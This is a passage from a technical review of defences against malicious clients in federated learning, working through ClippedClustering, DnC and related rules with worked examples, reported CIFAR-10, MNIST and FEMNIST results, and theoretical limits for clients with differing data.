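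This merges groups differently from the 2019 procedure, which always joins the most similar pair of clients that are still in different groups. More importantly, Li and colleagues apply the rule in every round, whether or not training has stalled, so the argument about opposing gradients doesn't carry over to most rounds. If a client flips the sign of its gradient, its update will still point away from the honest clients' updates, but other malicious updates may not.

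Unlike DnC, the rule doesn't need an estimate of the number of malicious clients. It also takes little computation, since 20 clients form only 190 pairs. However, the server always splits the clients into exactly two groups, even when everyone is honest or there are several kinds of malicious update to remove.

### The weakness of looking only at direction

Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker can send an update that points in the right direction but is far too long. The model then overshoots, and the server does not detect the attack. For example, the malicious client could send (100, 0) alongside the four honest updates from the DnC example.

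| Client | Update | Length | Update after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | (1, 0.2) |
| Honest | (1, −0.2) | 1.02 | (1, −0.2) |
| Honest | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.02, 0) |
| Honest | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| Malicious | (100, 0) | 100 | (1.02, 0) |

Without clipping, the server first merges the last three clients, whose updates point in exactly the same direction. The other two updates are each at a cosine distance of about 0.019 from this group, but 0.077 from each other, so one of them joins the group next. Which one joins depends on how the software breaks ties. The merging stops once two groups remain.

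If (1, 0.2) joins the larger group, that group's average is (25.75, 0.05). The honest average is (1, 0), and a plain average of all five updates is (20.8, 0). Clustering does worse than no defence here because it drops an honest client and keeps the malicious one.

### Capping the length

Li and colleagues deal with this by clipping every update before the grouping:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\right)$$

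The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. It records the length of every update it has received since training began and sets τ to the median. Li and colleagues chose the median partly because earlier research had found that it worked well across a range of federated learning tasks without tuning.

If the example is the first round of training, the recorded lengths are 0.8, 1.02, 1.02, 1.2 and 100, so τ is 1.02. Clipping shrinks the malicious update to (1.02, 0) but doesn't change any angle, so the server forms the same two groups as before. The larger group now has an average of about (0.96, 0.05). It still includes the malicious client, whose clipped update does no harm, and still leaves out the honest client with (1, −0.2).

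In this example, all of the protection comes from clipping. A plain average of the five clipped updates would be (0.97, 0), which is slightly closer to the honest average than the result with clustering. Clustering becomes useful if the attacker sends (−100, 0) instead. Clipping reduces this to (−1.02, 0), but the plain average would then be (0.56, 0), so the model would move only about half as far as it should. Clustering puts the malicious client in a group by itself, and the result is about (0.95, 0).

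### Why a minority can't control the threshold

The median stays at 1.02 whatever length the malicious client in the example chooses. In general, the attacker can move the threshold a little. Suppose five of 20 clients are malicious. If they send enormous updates in every round, a quarter of the recorded lengths are enormous, and the median rises to the length that two thirds of the honest updates stay below. If they always send tiny updates, the median falls to the length that one third of the honest updates stay below. Either way, the median remains a typical honest length, even if the attacker knows every honest update.

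The attacker can move the threshold further as the share of malicious clients grows. When 45 percent of clients are malicious, the attacker can raise the threshold to the 91st percentile of honest update lengths or lower it to the 9th.

The median covers the whole history, so it changes slowly. Suppose honest updates have length 5 for the first 100 rounds and length 1 from then on. Without an attack, τ stays at 5 until about round 200. If five of 20 clients send enormous updates throughout, τ stays at 5 until about round 300. From round 100 until τ falls, a malicious update can be five times as long as an honest one. How much this matters depends on how quickly updates shrink during training.

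Clipping also affects honest clients, since about half of all updates are longer than the median. It shortens those updates but doesn't lengthen the rest, so the server takes slightly smaller steps than it would without clipping. When clients have similar data, this has almost no effect on accuracy. Without an attack, ClippedClustering came within a point of a plain average on CIFAR-10.

### When one cut is not enough

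The forced split into two groups creates a different problem, which clipping doesn't solve. Suppose the four honest clients are joined by two malicious ones that send (−1, 0) and (0.1, 1). The honest clients merge first, which leaves three groups, so the server has to merge once more to get two. The update (0.1, 1) is at an average cosine distance of 0.90 from the honest clients and 1.10 from (−1, 0), so it joins the honest group.

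The server then discards (−1, 0) and averages the rest, which gives about (0.78, 0.2) with clipping. The discarded update acted as a decoy because it was so far from the others that the only cut separated it from them, leaving the other malicious update in the average. An unusual honest client could have the same effect by accident. In the tests that follow, all the malicious clients used the same attack at any one time, so none of the tests included a deliberate decoy.

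### Results on similar data

Li and colleagues compared a plain average with eight robust rules, including their own, using 20 clients, five of them malicious. Each client had 2,500 random CIFAR-10 training photos. The clients trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, for 6,000 rounds with FedSGD or 600 rounds with FedAvg, in which each client took 50 training steps per round. The table shows test accuracy in percent. IPM stands for inner product manipulation.

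| Attack | FedSGD, plain average | FedSGD, clustering | FedSGD, ClippedClustering | FedAvg, plain average | FedAvg, clustering | FedAvg, ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.35 | 81.80 | 81.58 | 80.19 | 80.15 | 79.71 |
| Small IPM | 81.22 | 79.64 | 80.34 | 76.18 | 77.74 | 78.80 |
| Large IPM | 10.00 | 10.00 | 81.32 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.44 |
| Sign flipping | 57.62 | 61.89 | 77.94 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.01 |
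| Label flipping | 75.86 | 76.37 | 79.18 | 69.45 | 75.61 | 63.07 |
| ALIE | 10.00 | 77.48 | 10.00 | 78.10 | 78.12 | 77.73 |
| Noise | 10.00 | 10.00 | 73.89 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.82 |

With FedAvg, ClippedClustering kept accuracy near 78 percent under every attack except label flipping. Some of those attacks tested the defense only weakly, since a plain average also kept about 78 percent under ALIE and 76 percent under the small version of inner product manipulation, in which each malicious client sends −0.5 times the honest average. With five such clients out of 20, the plain average still points in the same direction as the honest average and keeps 62.5 percent of its length.

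Clipping helped most against large vectors. In the large version of inner product manipulation, the malicious clients send −100 times the honest average, which turns the plain average into about −24 times the honest one. Clustering without clipping also failed against this attack, even though the malicious vectors point the opposite way to the honest average. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the vectors. Clipping doesn't change any angle, so clustering would split a given set of updates the same way with or without it. Clipping probably helps by limiting the damage when malicious updates end up in the larger group, where uncapped ones can ruin the model in a single round.

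Li and colleagues didn't test a plain average of clipped updates, so it is hard to tell how much clustering adds to clipping. Centred clipping failed against the large vectors, but that result doesn't settle the question, because centred clipping limits each update's distance from the previous round's result rather than its length, and doesn't use the median as its threshold.

On MNIST, ClippedClustering maintained high accuracy under every attack tested. Its lowest accuracy was 92.71 percent with FedSGD and 97.83 percent with FedAvg, compared with 97.04 and 98.15 percent without an attack.

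Li and colleagues conclude that ClippedClustering withstood more types of attack than the other rules when clients had similar data, and their results support that. But another rule sometimes did better in the worst case. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 63.07 percent for ClippedClustering and 65.01 percent for the coordinate-wise median. With FedSGD, each of the nine rules, including the plain average, fell below 25 percent accuracy under at least one attack.

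### Why single gradients are harder to sort

ALIE reduced the accuracy of models trained with ClippedClustering to the level of random guessing under FedSGD but hardly affected it under FedAvg. To find out why, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the updates of every pair of honest clients without an attack. With FedAvg and similar data, the updates pointed in almost identical directions. With FedSGD, the similarities varied widely and many were negative, even though the clients held the same kind of data.

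The difference comes from how many photos go into an update. In these tests, a FedSGD client computed its gradient on a batch of 64 photos, so chance strongly affected the gradient's direction. A FedAvg client took 50 steps with 64 photos each, or 3,200 in all, more than the 2,500 it had. Much of the random error averages out over so many photos. This fits Sattler and colleagues' earlier finding that weight changes are easier to separate than gradients.

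Such errors help ALIE in two ways. The attack can shift each parameter further when the honest updates vary more, and it starts from the honest average, where much of the random error has cancelled out. With an error of γ = 3, two honest updates have a similarity of about 0.1. If the attacker shifts every parameter by a quarter of its standard deviation, in a direction unrelated to the true gradient, the malicious update has a similarity of about 0.34 to each of the 15 honest updates. Because it is more similar to the honest updates than they are to each other, a server that groups by direction will tend to put it at the centre of the largest group.

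Larger batches should therefore help. γ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so an error of γ = 3 at 64 photos would fall to about 0.48 at 2,500, and the similarity between honest clients would rise from 0.1 to about 0.8. Li and colleagues ran FedSGD under ALIE with batches of 64, 128, 512 and 2,500 photos, and ClippedClustering became more robust as the batches grew. With 2,500 photos, which is all of a client's data, it reached an acceptable accuracy. A plain average and the trimmed mean also improved, but not enough to be useful. Li and colleagues don't recommend such large batches as a solution, because each step takes about 39 times as much computation as with 64 photos.

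The spread of honest directions can't be the whole explanation, because clustering without clipping faces the same spread and still reached 77.48 percent under ALIE with FedSGD. Li and colleagues don't explain why adding clipping reduced this to 10 percent. One possible factor is that clipping shortens the longest honest updates but not an ALIE update with a small shift, which is already shorter than most honest ones. This would give the attacker somewhat more weight in the average, but that may not be enough to cause so large a drop.

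### The label-flipping result

ClippedClustering with FedAvg did worst against label flipping, even though it is a simple attack. The malicious clients reverse the numbering of the ten classes, so class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8 and so on. In CIFAR-10, for example, they label aeroplanes as trucks and trucks as aeroplanes.

ClippedClustering ended at 63.07 percent, the lowest of all nine rules in this test. A plain average reached 69.45, clustering without clipping 75.61 and the coordinate-wise median 77.94. Li and colleagues found that label flipping hurt ClippedClustering more as the share of malicious clients grew. They call this surprising and don't offer a reason.

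Noise in the gradients is unlikely to explain the 12.5-point gap between the two versions of clustering, because honest FedAvg clients with similar data send updates that point in nearly the same direction. Clipping also doesn't move a malicious client from one group to the other in a given round. It can affect the grouping only indirectly, by changing the course of training and so the updates that clients send later. The comparison rests on one accuracy figure per rule and attack, with no range over repeated runs, so the gap could reflect a real weakness of clipping or an unlucky run.

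In the same tests, a single malicious client out of 20 was enough to endanger clustering without clipping if it used noise, sign flipping or the large version of inner product manipulation. ClippedClustering tolerated most attacks well, especially when few clients were malicious.

### An attack designed against ClippedClustering

Li and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on their own rule. They assume an attacker who sees every honest update and knows how the server groups them. The server caps long vectors, so the attack relies on direction. The malicious updates point as far from the true direction as possible while staying close enough to the largest honest group for the server to merge them into it.

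This does less damage when the honest clients' updates point in nearly the same direction, because malicious updates then have to point almost the same way to get into the group. If the honest directions are spread out, the server has to accept larger angles between updates.

The spread among honest updates also gives each malicious update more influence. Suppose every update has length 1 and two honest updates typically have a similarity of 0.9. Each honest update then moves the model about 0.95 in the direction the honest clients share, so 15 honest clients move it 14.2 in total. Five malicious clients pointing exactly the opposite way could cancel about a third of that. If the similarity is 0.1, each honest update contributes only about 0.32 in the shared direction, for a total of 4.7, and the same five clients could reverse it. Clustering is meant to remove these opposing updates, but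 it becomes less reliable as honest updates spread out, which is also when opposing updates have the most effect.

With FedSGD and clients that held similar data, ClippedClustering tolerated up to 15 percent malicious clients, or three out of 20, with little loss of accuracy. When more than 25 percent were malicious, the model's error on the test data fluctuated or rose during training. With FedAvg, ClippedClustering tolerated more, and the MNIST model converged at every share of malicious clients that Li and colleagues tried. The attack was much more effective when clients held different data.

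Like the adaptive attack on DnC, this one makes all the malicious updates identical, so it doesn't use decoys.

### No proof of robustness

ClippedClustering has no counterpart to DnC's Lemma 1. Li and colleagues note that clustering by direction has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave an analysis of their own version to future work. Clipping does limit the length of the average, because vectors no longer than τ can't have an average longer than τ. This rules out the huge jumps that a plain average allows. It doesn't limit the average's direction, though, and a model that takes many small steps the wrong way will still fail.

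A guarantee for clustering by direction would need an assumption about how similar honest updates are, and Li and colleagues found that this similarity varies widely between FedSGD and FedAvg. The guarantee would also have to account for the clustering splitting updates into only two groups, perhaps by limiting how many different kinds of update the attacker can send.

The evidence for the rule is so far experimental. In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) present software for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions. They used it to re-examine six rules, including DnC and ClippedClustering, in about 1,500 trials, and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated the robustness of such defences by testing too few settings. The same caution applies to the tests described here, which used 20 clients, two image datasets and one default share of malicious clients.

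### Other defences that group or filter updates

FLAME also groups updates and discards a group, but the servers never see any individual update. Clients split their updates into encrypted shares, and two servers compute the groups from the shares. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that FLAME treats the smallest group as malicious and fails if half or more of the clients are malicious. It also argues that FLAME copes badly with different client data because it groups the raw updates. *MUDGUARD* promotes a competing method, so its criticism needs some caution.

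*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* introduces SignGuard, which *Blades* also re-tests. Like ClippedClustering, SignGuard relies on statistics of the gradients the server receives. Some other defences need a clean dataset on the server to check each gradient against, and the server may not have one.

MUDGUARD uses clustering for its original purpose in federated learning, which is to train a separate model for each group of clients. The server averages each group separately, rather than keeping only one, and returns the result only to the clients in that group. It therefore doesn't need to decide which group is malicious. As long as the grouping is correct, malicious clients poison only their own model, even if they are the majority.

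Wang and colleagues first compute a modified cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which accounts for length as well as direction. They then represent each client by a list of its similarities to all the others, and group clients with similar lists. Two honest clients with different data may send dissimilar updates but still have similar lists. The grouping method, DBSCAN, forms groups from dense regions and doesn't fix their number in advance, so one decoy wouldn't take up the only split between groups.

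Wang and colleagues report that MUDGUARD's accuracy under untargeted attacks averaged about 0.8 points below that of ordinary federated learning without an attack. Targeted attacks, including those the researchers adapted to MUDGUARD, succeeded in at most 5 percent of cases. Much of the extra time and communication comes from the cryptography that hides updates from the servers. For a CIFAR-10 model, a round took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes of communication after optimisation, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

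Separate models also create risks. If the server puts an honest client in a malicious group by mistake, the attacker can subtract the malicious updates from the group's result and recover the honest client's update, which may reveal private data. A malicious client can also behave honestly to get into an honest group and receive its model. MUDGUARD adds random noise to the results to make such spying harder.

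Some federated learning systems train a separate model for each group of clients. They aim to group clients with similar data so that methods designed for similar data will work within each group. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, say that the robustness of these systems is still largely unexplored and find that existing defences against malicious clients are inadequate in these systems.

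## Why different client data hides malicious updates

DnC and ClippedClustering both filter updates by comparing them with one another, which works if honest updates are similar. When clients hold different data, two honest updates can differ from each other as much as a malicious update differs from an honest one.

### Two reasons why honest updates differ

An honest client computes its gradient on a sample of its data, so chance affects the result. The client's data may also differ from everyone else's, and then its gradient would differ even if it used every example it had. The update of client $i$ therefore has three parts:

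$$g_i = h + (h_i - h) + e_i$$

Here $h$ is the average gradient over all honest clients' data, $h_i$ is the gradient on all of client $i$'s data, and $e_i$ is the sampling noise. If the noise is independent of the differences between clients, the two variances add up in every direction:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + \sigma^2_{\text{clients}}$$

A larger batch reduces only the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 with batches of 64 photos, and the variance between clients along the same direction is 4. Lemma 1, which gives DnC's guarantee, requires malicious updates to lie at least $\sqrt{6\sigma^2/\varepsilon}$ from the honest mean. The table shows this distance when a fifth of the updates are malicious.

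| Client data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar (noise only) | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Different (noise and client differences) | 12.2 | 11.0 |

The larger batch extends the guarantee to malicious updates six times closer to the honest mean when clients hold similar data, but it hardly improves the guarantee when their data differ.

Grouping updates by direction has the same problem. Suppose each honest update is the sum of the average gradient, with length 1, noise of length 1, and a difference of length 2 caused by the client's data. If these parts are all at right angles, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 1 + 4), or about 0.17. Removing all the noise raises it only to 0.2. If the clients had the same data, removing the noise would raise it from 0.5 to 1.

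Li and colleagues found that larger batches helped ClippedClustering withstand ALIE, but they tested this only on similar data, so the result doesn't show that larger batches would help when clients' data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that larger batches don't make gradients more alike when each client holds different classes. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, explain that malicious clients can do harm only by exploiting noise when clients' data are similar, so reducing noise is a remedy. They add that early research suggests noise reduction helps little when the data differ.

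In FedAvg, taking many local steps averages out much of the noise but also moves each client further towards a model that suits its own data. Li and colleagues found that honest FedAvg updates pointed in less similar directions when the clients' data differed.

Noise also changes from round to round, while differences in data persist. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 1 to 0.1, but a client whose data place its updates 2 away from the mean stays about 2 away. A rule that drops an honest client because of noise will probably drop a different one in the next round, but if it drops a client because of its data, it will tend to drop the same client again, and the model may never learn patterns found only in that client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must select each honest client about equally often, in addition to selecting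 honest updates.

### One example, two different mistakes

In the earlier example, the honest clients sent (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0). Now suppose the first two have unusual data and send (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead. The honest average is still (1, 0). A sign-flipping attacker with data like the first client's would send (−1, −3), the opposite of that client's update.

With the original honest updates, both rules would have removed only (−1, −3), and Lemma 1 applied to any malicious update at least 0.77 from the honest mean. With the new updates, the largest honest variance rises from 0.02 to 4.5, which raises that minimum distance to 11.6. The malicious update is only 3.6 from the honest mean, so the lemma no longer applies to it.

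The five updates average (0.6, −0.6) and vary most along the nearly vertical direction of about (0.20, 0.98). Each rule treats the clients as follows.

| Client | Update | Update minus average | DnC score | Group in ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 3) | (0.4, 3.6) | 13.0 | Larger |
| Honest | (1, −3) | (0.4, −2.4) | 5.1 | Smaller |
| Honest | (1.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 | Larger |
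| Honest | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | Larger |
| Malicious | (−1, −3) | (−1.6, −2.4) | 7.2 | Smaller |

With $m = 1$, DnC drops the honest client that sent (1, 3), keeps the malicious one and returns (0.5, −1.5). The direction of greatest spread now mostly reflects differences among the honest clients. The malicious update also pulls the average away from (1, 3), which makes (1, 3) look even more unusual.

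With ClippedClustering, the server clips nothing, because three of the five updates share the largest length, about 3.16, which is therefore also the median. The server first merges (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0), which point in the same direction. It then merges the malicious update with (1, −3), at a cosine distance of only 0.2. The update (1, 3) joins the first pair, and the server averages these three to get (1, 1).

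DnC wrongly keeps a malicious update. ClippedClustering removes it but also removes an honest one, so its result is still wrong because none of the remaining updates balances (1, 3). DnC's result is 1.58 away from the honest average and ClippedClustering's is 1 away. Both are further from it than the plain average of all five updates, which is 0.72 away.

A more cautious setting, $m = 2$, doesn't help DnC here. DnC then drops both (1, 3) and the malicious update, and returns (1, −1). This is the same kind of mistake that ClippedClustering makes, and the result is also 1 away from the right answer.

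Either rule can remove an honest client even when no one is attacking. Without the malicious client, DnC with $m = 1$ still drops one client. The two unusual clients tie for the highest score, so it drops one of them and returns (1, 1) or (1, −1). ClippedClustering still forms two groups, so it also isolates one of the two unusual clients. In the first round, clipping reduces the error slightly, and the result is about (0.90, 0.69) or (0.90, −0.69).

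Karimireddy and colleagues give a similar example for older rules. An odd number of honest clients split almost evenly between reporting −1 and +1, so the true average is close to zero. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return −1 or +1, although neither value represents the clients as a whole.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that honest gradients computed on highly varied data do not point in a single direction, so DnC cannot reliably detect malicious ones. They call this a limitation of the current DnC and leave fixing it to future work.

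### Copying an honest client

Differences between honest clients also allow an attack that requires no abnormal updates. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all the malicious clients send copies of one honest client's update. The server can't distinguish a copy from the original by its values, and the attacker could add a little noise to the copies to evade a check for exact duplicates.

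Copying an honest client's update gives that client's data extra weight. This distorts the average when clients have different data, but does little harm when their data is similar, because any honest update is then a fair sample of the rest. Suppose the malicious client in the example also sends (1, 3). The plain average shifts from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6). DnC then gives (1, −3) the highest score, 13.0 compared with 5.8 for each of the two identical updates, and drops it. The average of the remaining updates is (1, 1.5), so filtering makes the shift two and a half times as large.

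In ClippedClustering, the two identical updates are as close to the middle pair as (1, −3) is. The result is (1, 1.5) or (1, −1), depending on how the software breaks the tie.

To choose which honest client to copy, an attacker using Karimireddy and colleagues' method finds the direction in which the honest updates vary most and picks the client whose update lies furthest along it. DnC looks for suspicious clients along much the same direction, so the attack exploits the calculation DnC uses to detect attackers.

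### Why no rule can always tell the difference

Suppose eight of ten clients report 0 and the other two report 1. The right answer is the average of the honest reports, which is 0 if the two are malicious and 0.2 if all ten are honest and the two just have unusual data.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 0 is wrong by 0.2 if everyone is honest, and an answer of 0.2 is wrong by 0.2 if two clients are malicious. The best compromise is 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 in both cases, because any other answer is wrong by more than that in one of them.

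Neither a more sophisticated filtering rule nor a longer record of past rounds can avoid this problem, because malicious clients can behave in every round exactly as honest clients with unusual data would. The server can improve its odds only with other information, for example a dataset of its own that shows whether such unusual data exist.

The server could also use a limit on how much honest clients can differ. If it knew that honest reports were never more than 0.1 apart, it could rule out the case in which everyone is honest. Similar client data provide such a limit, apart from noise. Without any limit, the two clients could report 1,000 instead of 1, and the unavoidable error would grow from 0.1 to 100. Allouah and colleagues therefore state that no meaningful guarantee is possible without a bound on the differences between honest clients.

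### How large the unavoidable error is

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about training. They assume that, at every setting of the model, the gradients of the honest clients lie on average no more than a squared distance $\zeta^2$ from their common mean:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of honest clients, $f_j$ is the loss (the model's error) on client $j$'s data, and $f$ is the average of these losses. The share of malicious clients is at most $\delta$. The theorem states that for any training method, there are loss functions that satisfy this condition but leave the method with an error of at least the following order:

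$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x})\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x}) - f^\star] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

In these formulas, $\hat{x}$ is the final model, $f^\star$ is the lowest possible average loss, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss functions, which are smooth and bowl-shaped. Ω means "at least some constant times". Using more gradients or training longer does not lower this floor.

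The proof is the ten-client example written as loss functions. A share δ of the clients have gradients that differ from everyone else's by $\zeta/\sqrt{\delta}$. The server receives the same gradients whether these clients are honest or malicious, but the best model is different in each case. In at least one case, the squared gradient at the final model is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$. With δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 0.2, this is 0.01, the square of the unavoidable error of 0.1 in the example.

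The printed proof gives a matching minimum loss of $\delta\zeta^2/(4\mu)$, but its functions produce only half that, $\delta\zeta^2/(8\mu)$. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only the order of magnitude.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that some methods reach a squared gradient of order δζ², so the floor can't be much higher in general. These methods combine momentum, in which each client averages its recent gradients to reduce noise, with an aggregation rule that meets a formal definition of robustness. Krum and the geometric median meet this definition if the server first averages the updates in random groups, a step called bucketing. None of these papers proves this for DnC or ClippedClustering.

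The floor is a worst case, and there is a way around it. If one model can fit every client's data at the same time, all the honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches that model. The differences between them then shrink too, and a malicious client has less and less room to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this by replacing the fixed limit ζ² with one that shrinks along with the average gradient:

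$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le B^2 \lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

They prove that under this condition training can reach the point where the average gradient is zero despite malicious clients, and they argue that models with enough parameters typically satisfy it. But the proof requires $B^2$ to be below $1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule and is smaller for better rules. Even with $c = 1$ and a fifth of the clients malicious, the squared differences between clients would have to average less than a twelfth of the squared length of the average gradient, which is a strict requirement when clients hold different classes. A large model may remove the floor in principle, but this result doesn't show that it does so under strong heterogeneity.

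### How many malicious clients any rule can tolerate

The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which no method can guarantee a useful result. It is one half when clients have similar data, but Allouah and colleagues showed that it can be lower when their data differ.

They allow for two kinds of difference. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss of client $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average honest loss, the condition is

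$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\rVert^2$$

$G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B^2$ lets the disagreement grow as the model moves away from the best one. Setting $B = 0$ gives the condition that Karimireddy and colleagues use for their floor. That condition can fail even in simple linear regression, where one client's gradient may be $w$ while another's is always zero, so the gap between them has no upper limit.

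For an average honest loss that is smooth and bowl-shaped, with $G$ above zero, Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\epsilon$ on all such problems only if

$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)m}\cdot G^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an error in the loss, not the share of malicious clients. For loss functions that aren't bowl-shaped, such as those of neural networks, a similar limit applies to the squared gradient, with 1/4 in place of $1/(8\mu)$.

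The table shows what this means when five of 20 clients are malicious, the number Li and colleagues used. The last column gives the fraction that multiplies $G^2/(8\mu)$ in the formula.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Error factor with 5 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | No guarantee possible |

A majority of honest clients isn't enough because some honest clients may have little influence on the result. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$. Five clients have the loss $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$. Another five have the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. The remaining ten have the loss $0.005w^2$, which is also lowest at zero but rises much more slowly.

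If the five clients that favour 10 are malicious, the best model for the honest clients is $w = 0$. If the five that strongly favour zero are malicious, the best model is about 9.8, because the ten weak losses have little effect on the average compared with the five strong ones. The server can't tell these cases apart, so its model must be off by at least 4.9 in one of them. If the ten weak clients favoured zero as strongly as the other five, the best models would be 0 and 3.3, and the unavoidable error would be 1.7. As the ten weak losses become flatter, the smallest possible $B^2$ approaches 2 and the breakdown point approaches one quarter, which is the share of malicious clients in this example.

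Allouah and colleagues observed failures at a similar share of malicious clients. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and up to nine malicious clients that flipped the signs of their updates. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, all combined with a step designed for different client data. All four failed once there were four or more malicious clients, which is more than a quarter of the total. The result fits the theorem but doesn't prove that the limit it describes caused the failures. The experiment covers four rules and one attack, so another rule might have tolerated more attackers on the same data.

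$B$ is also hard to know in practice. For bowl-shaped losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ now describes the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu = 5$, then $B^2 = 9$ and the breakdown point is 9 percent. A smaller $B^2$ might also satisfy the condition, so the breakdown point of a given system may be higher.

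### Which errors a better rule could avoid

The theorems concern the best possible method, and a particular rule can do much worse. To measure the gap, *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives each aggregation rule a coefficient κ, the smallest number such that the rule's squared error is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the malicious clients send. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, no rule can have a κ below $m/(n-2m)$. This limit is 1/3 when a fifth of the clients are malicious and about 0.01 when 1 percent are.

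As the number of attackers falls, κ for Krum and the two medians approaches 1 instead of 0, apart from constant factors, so their error can remain as large as the variance between honest clients even if almost everyone is honest. Allouah and colleagues prove that this part of the error is avoidable, because averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying these rules brings κ down to the order of the limit.

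They don't calculate κ for DnC or ClippedClustering, but a simple case shows that ClippedClustering has the same weakness as the medians. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, and 51 send the update (1, −3) while 49 send (1, 3). The right answer is the average, (1, −0.06). ClippedClustering keeps only the larger group and returns (1, −3), so its squared error is 96 percent of the variance. DnC's error depends on $m$, the number of attackers the server assumes. With $m = 1$ it drops one client and returns (1, −0.09), and with $m = 20$ it returns about (1, −0.83).

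DnC's more serious weakness is that it can fail to filter out malicious updates. Attackers can cause this failure more easily when clients have different data, but Choudhary and colleagues also caused it when clients had similar data.

Part of the error in the five-client example is unavoidable. If the server knows that exactly one client is malicious but not which one, there are five possible honest averages. The two furthest apart are (1, 0), if the malicious client sent (−1, −3), and (0.5, −1.5), if it sent (1, 3). They are 1.58 apart, so no rule can guarantee an error below half that distance, 0.79. The answer (0.75, −0.75) achieves this bound whichever client is malicious.

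DnC's answer, (0.5, −1.5), would equal the honest average if the client that sent (1, 3) were malicious. In the example, the malicious client sent (−1, −3), so DnC's answer is 1.58 away from the honest average, twice the unavoidable error. ClippedClustering's answer, (1, 1), is 1 away in the example but would be 2.55 away if (1, 3) were the malicious update. The plain average would be at most 0.91 away whichever client were malicious, but only because none of the five updates is very large.

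## What tests on image data show when clients differ

The theorems cover the worst possible loss functions, so they don't predict how much accuracy an actual image model would lose. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured the drop in accuracy with DnC on FEMNIST, a dataset of digits and letters handwritten by 3,400 people. Each writer is one client, so the differences between clients come from the writers rather than an artificial split.

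### DnC on the handwriting of 3,400 people

The model had to tell 62 characters apart. The server drew 60 clients at random in each of 1,500 rounds, and 20 percent of clients were malicious. Without an attack, the model trained with DnC reached 86.6 percent accuracy.

When attackers could see the honest updates, Min-Sum lowered accuracy with DnC on FEMNIST by 79.3 points, to 7.3 percent, and the adaptive attack lowered it by 78.6 points. Attackers with the same knowledge lowered DnC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 6.3 points when clients held similar data. Attackers who couldn't see the honest updates lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by at most 12.7 points.

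The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of DnC and earlier rules, each under the most damaging attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried on it.

| Rule | No attack | Attacker sees honest updates | Attacker doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 86.6 | 7.3 | 73.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| AFA | 84.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.7 | 57.0 | 61.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.1 | 46.9 | 57.3 |
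| Krum | 69.3 | 39.3 | 61.3 |

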